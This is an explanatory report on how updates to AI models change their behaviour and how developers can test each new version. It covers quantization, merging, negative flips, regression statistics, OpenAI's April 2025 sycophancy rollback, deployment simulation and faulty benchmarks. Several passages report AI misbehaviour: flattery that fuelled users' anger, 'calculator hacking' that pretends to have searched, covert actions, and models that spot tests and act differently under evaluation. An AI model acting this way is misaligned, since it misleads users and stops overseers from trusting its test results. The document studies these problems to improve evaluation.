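In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this idea on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. In another, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of requests, down from 45.0%. The third model showed no significant change in either test. Llama also refused more harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

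Kaya then made versions whose weights differed from the originals by as much as the 4-bit models' weights did, but in other directions. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's compliance with harmful requests on the test where ordinary 4-bit rounding had an effect.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors with their signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
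| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| A different 4-bit method, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Only the ordinary 4-bit results differ significantly from zero, but both reversed versions differ clearly from the ordinary ones. The direction of the errors matters here, as it does in the two-weight example. Individual random errors moved Llama's compliance rate up or down by as much as 7 points. Size matters too. Doubling or halving the ordinary errors without changing their direction changed the effect roughly in proportion. With half the error, Llama still complied 5.8 points less often, although there was barely any change in its predictions of ordinary text, which developers often use as a quick check on a compressed model.

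The 8-bit versions kept their overall rates, but in one test between 3% and 10% of individual answers changed label. Some of those were negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because a model judged most of the answers. When Kaya labelled a sample by hand, the estimate for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 6.2 to 19.4 points.

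In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with less compressed baselines. In ten of the 45, text quality fell little or not at all, while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a Llama model with a billion weights, even though its score on one measure of quality rose by 8.5 points. None of the 16 versions with 5, 6 or 8 bits changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points, according to the study's main grading model. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

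### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two fine-tuned models, for instance by averaging them, without further training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with a billion weights to grade medical requests on four levels of harm, and another to refuse harmful requests. The first copy graded 77% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88% of attacks. They then merged the copies in four ways. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but none graded more than 12.9% of requests correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

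To leave the grades unchanged, the refusal update would have to be at right angles to the grades' sensitivities to weight changes. It was almost at right angles to the grading update, but that is a different condition and doesn't rule out interference. The refusal update was also four to five times larger than the grading update in every layer. Simple averaging halves each update, so the grading update may also have become too weak to work even on its own. This is one pair of updates to one small model, so it can't show how often merging causes such losses.

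In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging had a narrower effect. When researchers merged chat models back towards their versions from before chat training, safety scores for toxic language fell, but scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, between 60% and 62% for one model.

### Keeping the effects local

Some updates seem to leave other behaviour unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned models on good answers to the same prompts as the bad ones, and misbehaviour outside the training field stayed near zero. Qi and colleagues also used harmless data but found large losses, though their data, models and training settings were different. A developer can't use either study to predict which harmless updates will leave other behaviour unchanged.

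Schreiber and Goldstein tried stopping the training early. They saved copies of each model during 40 training steps and looked for the last one that was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, this copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. But it came as early as step 8 in some runs and as late as step 36 in another, so a developer can't choose a safe number of steps in advance. They also counted "no significant drop" as safe, the same weak standard as in the template by Lee and colleagues.

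Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At 3% of the usual rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Other methods act on the training data, the model's internal features or the merging process. In work that Schreiber and Goldstein summarise, Tan and colleagues modified the training data and cut misalignment from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Casademunt and colleagues used internal features to guide training and reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models. *AlignMerge* (2025) proposes a merging method with a budget for how much alignment the model may lose. Researchers have shown that these methods limit changes in scores on particular tests, but not that they limit changes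 in behaviour the tests leave out.

### Predicting side effects from inside the model

Some interpretability researchers try to predict what an update will do by studying a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active on text by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature became more active even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

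This could give a developer an early warning. But Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. They note that finding an unknown problem would be harder.

Two other studies look at the model before the update. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning uses a persona already in the model, which would help explain why different kinds of bad data have similar effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This comes closest to a dependency map, since a developer could use it to decide where to test first. However, it predicts a known side effect and can't show that everything else will stay the same.

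Other internal measures have failed to predict behaviour. Rao and colleagues found that sudden turns in an adapter's weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's answers. Kadadekar tried four internal measures on compressed models. One of them, the direction in the model's activity associated with refusal, stayed almost the same in every compressed version measured (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in versions that had lost many of their refusals.

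### Two attempts to restore traceability

Safety engineers have instead traced links outside the network. Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) present a semi-automated method in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*. It starts with a change in the input space, the range of inputs that the component may receive. It then analyses how the change affects the datasets and performance requirements, and recommends what safety engineers should do. They focus on arguments that the developer used sufficient data. They built the method into FASTEN, a safety-engineering program, and demonstrated it on a component that detects pedestrians for automated driving.

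Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images. An analysis of this kind could trace the change to the test set, which contains no such images, and then to the claim that the program finds 95% of strokes. The developer would then know that the claim needs new evidence. Like other tracing methods, though, the analysis treats the model as a single unit and does not trace links inside it.

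Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, start from a method used to retrain image-recognition networks. In transfer learning, a developer keeps some layers of the network fixed and retrains the others. Picardi and colleagues, who work at the University of York, want to treat the safety case in the same way, keeping some parts and reassessing the rest. Their process has three stages:

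1. During initial development, the developer writes a safety case and sets up monitors for the assumptions behind it. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, one monitor would detect other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining it.
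3. If retraining is necessary, the developer plans it so that as much of the model and the safety case as possible can stay fixed, then repeats only the affected assurance work.

The process could save work on checking data. If version B uses all of version A's training scans plus some new ones, the developer can keep the earlier checks on the old scans' diagnoses and check only the diagnoses for the new scans. But retraining only the final layer can change any score, even though the other layers stay fixed, because every scan passes through the final layer.

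Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes to the data may affect a model unpredictably. They present the process as a concept and say they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally.

### What the size of a change can still support

The argument is strongest when part of the system doesn't change. The hospital could use version B only for images from the new scanner and keep version A for the rest. If the program reliably sends each scan to the right version, version A's results stay the same, whatever version B does. The developer would still have to consider the shared queue, because more flags from the new scanner could delay unflagged scans from the old ones.

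The size of a change to the weights can help the developer decide how much to test. The results for 8-bit compression give some reason to expect that it would have little effect on the overall share of strokes the stroke program finds. But those results come from chat models and tests of refusal, so the developer would still have to check this on scans and see whether the program misses more strokes of rare kinds. Kaya's results suggest that a smaller step in a direction already tested will have a smaller effect, but a new training run is likely to move the weights in a different direction.

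The number of new scans, the number of weights changed and the computing power used for training, which some laws use as a threshold, are even less informative, because they measure the work that went into an update and not how the update changed the model. Even the same training recipe can give different results, as it did for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore recommends fine-tuning and testing several times to estimate how safe a recipe is. For the stroke program, this would show how much the results vary, but the developer would still have to test the exact weights the hospital will use.

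## Regression testing the new version

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check whether something that worked before has stopped working. For ordinary code, the result is usually pass or fail. If the scan-fetching routine delivered all 200 sample images before an update and 199 after it, an engineer looks for the bug. A trained model never gets every case right, and retraining nearly always fixes some cases and breaks others. The developer therefore needs a rule, written before the test, for how much breakage is acceptable.

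### Comparing the versions scan by scan

Suppose the developer runs both versions of the stroke program on the same 5,000 old scans, for which specialists have confirmed the diagnoses. An error is either a missed stroke or a flag on a healthy scan. Version A makes 250 errors and version B makes 220.

| | Version B right | Version B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A right | 4,630 | 120 | 4,750 |
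| Version A wrong | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 4,780 | 220 | 5,000 |

Accuracy rises by 0.6 percentage points, from 95.0% to 95.6%. That figure hides 120 newly misread scans (negative flips), or 2.4% of the total.

McNemar's test checks whether the improvement could be luck. It uses only the 270 scans on which exactly one version was right. If the versions were equally accurate, fixes and breakages should be about equally common, and the test measures how far they are from an even split:

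(150 − 120)² / (150 + 120) = 900 / 270 ≈ 3.33

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). By the usual 5% standard, the developer can't claim that version B is more accurate.

A change-impact argument needs only the weaker claim that version B is not worse by more than the non-inferiority margin. Say the developer set that margin at half a percentage point. The measured difference in error rate, Δ, is −0.6 points, and its standard error, which describes how much the result would vary between samples of scans, is

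√(270 − 30²/5,000) / 5,000 ≈ 0.33 points

The upper 95% confidence limit is then −0.6 + 1.645 × 0.33, or about −0.06 points. This is well under the margin, so version B passes. (The limit even falls just below zero, because it considers luck in one direction only, while the p-value above counts both.)

Using the same scans for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard scan tends to be hard for both. With a separate set of scans for each version, the developer would need about 8,300 per version to get the same standard error, and could not count negative flips.

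The developer has to justify the margin by its effect on patients. At a hospital that takes 50 emergency head scans a day, half a point allows about 90 more misread scans a year. A margin chosen after the results are known proves nothing, since the developer can always pick one that version B meets. Small losses can also add up. Ten successive updates could each lose 0.4 points and pass, leaving a program 4 points worse than the one in the original safety case. To prevent this, the developer can compare every new version with the original baseline as well as with the version before it.

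Version B has passed, but it would misread the scans of 120 patients in the sample whose scans version A read correctly. If all errors did equal harm, the 150 fixes would more than make up for these new errors. But the new errors may be more dangerous than the old ones. Radiologists may also have learned where version A fails and may double-check those scans, while trusting the program on the kinds of scan that version B gets wrong.

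### Research on negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) drew attention to negative flips in image classification with *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the new model to imitate the old one, with more weight on images the old model had classified correctly, because imitating it everywhere would also preserve its mistakes. They found even fewer flips when the old model was an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined.

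The same year, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reported negative flips in language models across the tasks of GLUE, then a standard set of language tests. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to chat-era models. Its training method removed up to 40% of the negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2. The paper also counted cases in which both versions were wrong in different ways, because a user may have learned to work around the old mistake.

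These methods reduce negative flips but do not eliminate them, and a developer who rents a model from another company can't use them. That developer can still count flips, provided the test contains the right cases. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a test that lacked them. It asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". The model's default answer had changed, but testing only primes made this look like the loss of a skill.

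Tests of refusal can mislead in the same way. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* on a November 2026 paper by the AI company Anthropic. The paper warns that a model can score well on refusals by turning down every question about suicide, although a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, because a model may refuse a request at first and comply after several follow-up questions. It also warns of contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. Version B's developer should check for this, because the additional training scans could include some of the 5,000 test scans, and only version B would have seen those answers before the test.

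### Testing for each kind of harm

Healthy scans outnumber strokes, so overall accuracy says little about missed strokes, the program's main hazard. Suppose the same 5,000 scans divide as follows:

| Scans | Number | A's errors | B's errors | Fixed by B | Broken by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 500 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Healthy | 4,500 | 230 | 190 | 145 | 105 |

Version B raises fewer false alarms than version A but misses 50% more strokes. It finds 94% of strokes, down from 96%, so it no longer meets the safety case's claim of at least 95%. The upper limit for the increase in missed strokes is about 3.5 percentage points, seven times the margin, so the update fails on scans that show strokes even though it passed on all scans together.

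Even a harmless update would probably fail this stricter test. If the two versions missed the same number of strokes and disagreed on 4% of them, as here, the upper limit with 500 strokes would still be about 1.5 points. The developer would need about 9,900 strokes for an 80% chance of meeting a half-point margin. The developer can collect extra stroke scans from other hospitals or argue for a wider margin, but a small sample doesn't justify skipping the test.

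Dividing strokes further by type, scanner or patient age creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If the developer makes 20 independent comparisons and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a sign of harm, a harmless update has a 64% chance of causing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0025. This reduces false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect, which benefits a developer who wants to release the update.

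If version B has to meet the non-inferiority margin in every subgroup, an update with an unacceptable loss in any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing, without any correction for multiple comparisons. This requirement also makes harmless updates more likely to fail. If a harmless update had an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. A developer can therefore set margins in advance for the few subgroups where an error would do most harm, and treat a bad result in any other subgroup as a reason to collect more scans of that kind.

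The test needs a correction when the developer gets several chances to pass. Suppose the developer trains ten candidate models, all exactly at the limit the margin allows, and releases any that passes. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Testing the chosen model again on new scans removes most of this advantage.

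### When the same input gives different answers

The stroke program gives the same score each time it reads a scan, apart from small rounding differences. A language model usually doesn't, so differences between two runs of the same version can look like a regression. Suppose a chatbot answers each test question safely 90% of the time. If a developer runs version A once and an identical version B once, on average 9% of the questions (0.9 × 0.1) will get a safe answer from A and an unsafe one from B, and the developer will record this as the negative-flip rate. Running version A twice shows how many flips to expect without an update.

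Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It compares the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts with the chance that it succeeds every time. For the chatbot above, these would be 99.999% and 59% over five attempts. The second measure is usually closer to what a safety claim requires, since a user can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly. Princeton found a substantial gap between the two measures in every model it tested. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

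Repeated runs can't replace a varied set of questions. With n questions and k runs of each version on each question, the variance of the measured difference (the square of its standard error) is

(τ² + σ²/k) / n

where τ² describes how much the true difference between the versions varies from one question to another, and σ² describes the randomness of a single pair of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. A thousand runs of ten questions can give a precise answer about those ten questions and say little about the rest.

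### The limit for rare harm

Suppose version B never fails in some especially dangerous way in n test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of

p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 scans without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 scans without a failure.

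Comparing two versions is much harder. Suppose the failure affects 1 scan in 10,000 with version A and 2 in 10,000 with version B. With separate samples, a one-sided 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the number of scans needed for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998] / (0.0001)² ≈ 185,000

A hospital that takes 50 scans a day would need ten years to collect enough scans to distinguish version A from version B. In 5,000 scans, version A would fail 0.5 times on average and version B once, so a test of that size has almost no chance of telling them apart.

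Pairing helps most if version B repeats all of version A's failures and adds as many new ones. Five new failures with none fixed would then pass the 5% threshold. An 80% chance of finding that many would require about 67,000 scans, which is still more than most hospitals could supply. For rare and severe failures, a developer needs something other than a random sample, such as a collection of difficult cases or a safeguard that limits the damage. Difficult cases reveal failures sooner, but they don't show how often those failures will happen in normal use.

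### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these calculations assume that someone has decided what to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had expected the changes to be fairly subtle and had not announced them in advance.

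A week later, OpenAI described the tests in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations concentrated on severe harms. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

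Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

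OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined to cause the sycophancy. The update made more use of users' feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This account comes from OpenAI, which made the error, and outsiders can't verify its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the A/B tests were a poor check on the update because they measured users' approval, which is close to what the training had just rewarded. A larger sample would only have made the favourable result more certain. The testers' unease was the only warning before release, and OpenAI had no rule for weighing it against the test results.

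### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried a method that depends less on guessing which behaviours will change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
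3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind appears, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate, and deceptive actions. Another model labelled the answers. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and it excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

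The measurements after release show how often a newer version does worse. The table gives the number of answers per 100,000 in real use for five of the categories.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
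| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The model may not have caused all of these changes. For a typical category, the rate varied more within a single version than between successive versions, partly because users' requests and OpenAI's system prompts also changed.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the standard tests 7 times (54%). Three of the standard tests' six misses were for extremism, where they found no failures in any version and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16 times. The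 simulation was right in six comparisons where the standard tests were wrong, and wrong in two where they were right, a split that chance could easily produce.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They also compared the simulation with the crudest form of the change-impact argument, a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8. The no-change forecast did well on average because many rates hardly moved, but it could not identify the ones that did.

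The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but the researchers showed this only in hindsight and only for this one, fairly common behaviour.

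Regression testing also cannot reliably detect rare harm. With about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, the researchers expected to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared in at least 1 answer in 35,000. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Sessions in which agents use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model could do real damage by sending messages or changing files. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judging model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the matching code and records of earlier tool responses.

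The Brazilian bank Nubank uses a simpler simulation to screen its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank can simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration this way. Nubank replaces any tool that could change a customer's records with a stand-in, so the screen doesn't test the real versions of those tools. By the 3/n rule, 100 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Nubank therefore follows the simulation with tests on real customers.

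The hospital could do the equivalent for the stroke program by running version B on last month's scans without showing anyone its flags. It would already know most of the diagnoses, but it would not learn how radiologists respond to the new flags.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a newer model may recognise tests that an older one did not. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare standard tests of ability and safety with real conversations.

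| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, asked directly, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's own reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model's own reasoning considers how others will oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. All three rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones. The first row measures whether the model can identify a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. This doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it answered.

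*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model's recognition that it is being tested can distort a comparison between versions. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing, the rate of such actions across 26 tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But o3 also mentioned more often that it was being tested, in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. According to the news site The Decoder, covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added them.

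Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test checked whether agents respect warnings. Agents that guessed its purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they should resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

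An update could therefore raise a score without improving behaviour in use. Suppose version A guesses the purpose of such a test correctly in half its runs and makes the wrong guess in the rest, while version B guesses correctly in 80% of its runs. With the success rates above and no other differences, version A scores about 42% and version B about 54%. Neither pairing nor a larger sample would reveal the mistake. A developer can look for it by comparing how often each version mentions the test and the purpose each gives for it, but this works only if the model writes such reasoning down.

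OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, gives fixed tests a limited role. Developers can use them to compare generations of models, find regressions and check whether a repair worked. But fixed tests cover only known risks in selected settings, according to the news agency РБК-Украина's summary of the article, so OpenAI also observes real use and has AI agents search for failures. Those agents can find problems that no fixed test includes, but their results depend on their access and computing power, and don't show how common a problem is in real use.

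OpenAI also warns, according to Infobae, that a test setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If that happens and the developer keeps the old test, it will seem realistic to version A but artificial to version B. If the developer writes a more realistic test for version B, the result can't be compared with version A's old score, so the developer has to run version A on the new test too.

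## When the evaluation tools change too

Version B showed a gain over version A in the 5,000-scan test, assuming that the scoring had not changed. Suppose instead that an engineer replaced the scoring script between the two tests. The old script counted 250 errors for version A, and the new one counted 220 for version B. The difference of 30 could come from the model, the script or both.

A crossed comparison separates the two by running both versions under both sets of tools:

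| | Old script | New script |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 250 errors (5.0%) | 200 errors (4.0%) |
| Version B | 270 errors (5.4%) | 220 errors (4.4%) |

The developer first compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and saw a gain of 0.6 percentage points. Under either script, though, version B makes 20 more errors than version A, a loss of 0.4 points. The new script also counts 50 fewer errors than the old one for the same model. The apparent gain is the sum of these two effects:

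220 − 250 = (220 − 200) + (200 − 250) = 20 − 50 = −30

The update now fails the test it seemed to pass. If the versions again disagree on 270 scans, the standard error is still about 0.33 points, so the upper 95% limit for the loss is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.33, or about 0.94 points, well above the half-point margin.

In this example, both scripts lead to the same conclusion about the update. But if the old script had counted 240 errors for version B, B would be better than A under the old script and worse under the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the script depends on which model it scores. Averaging the two results would hide this disagreement. The developer would have to find the scans that the scripts score differently and ask specialists which script is right.

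The scoring script works on recorded flags, so the developer can fill all four cells without running either model again, as long as somebody kept version A's flag for every scan. A change to the way the program prepares images takes more work to check, because it alters what the model receives and the developer has to run both versions again.

Sometimes the old tooling no longer works, for example because a supplier has withdrawn the model that graded the answers. The developer can still compare the two versions by running both under the new tooling. But version A's old score can't be used as a baseline, and the developer has to check that version A still meets the safety case's claims under the new scoring.

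The comparison is harder if version A is no longer available. If only the grader has changed, the developer can regrade version A's saved answers with the new one. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the effect of the new tools by running other models under both sets, assuming that the change would have affected version A in the same way. If that assumption is not well enough supported, version B needs its own safety evidence.

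### METR's new tasks and software

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) changed two parts of its tooling. It enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, revising or removing some old ones, and moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It then ran three models in all four combinations, with these results in minutes:

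| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new software lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for o3's first figure runs from 49 to 171 minutes. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks. Three other models showed no significant difference, so a developer could not have used them to predict the effect on o3.

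METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models, partly because some were no longer available. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so the ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A crossed comparison can show that the old and new tasks give different results, but the developer still has to decide which tasks better represent the system's real use.

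### Faulty tasks

Developers also change tasks because they find mistakes in them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, one test required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The audit skipped the easier tasks, so it doesn't give a rate for the whole set, but the 82 faulty tasks it found mean the rate is at least 16%.

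OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

Mathematics tests have had similar problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical questions. A month later, the research institute had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

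These faults can hide a loss even when both versions take the same test. If a task rejects every correct answer, both versions fail it, so it can't show that the new one is worse. If 30% of tasks were like this, a real loss of 0.7 points on the sound tasks would appear as 0.49 points overall, just inside a half-point margin. Tests that are too lenient can also hide a loss, because they pass incomplete repairs as well as complete ones.

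Faulty tasks can also make an update look better than it is. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the test required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned it, a sign of contamination.

### Prompts and surrounding software

The software around a model during a test is called a harness, or scaffold. It sends the model instructions, carries out its requests to use tools, and controls how much of the earlier conversation remains available to the model.

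ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the Astra model's scores on two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
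|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores on the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings. Switching harnesses changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, only the lower figure came from the standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the tooling. TNW admits it published the same comparison. With both models on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large improvement.

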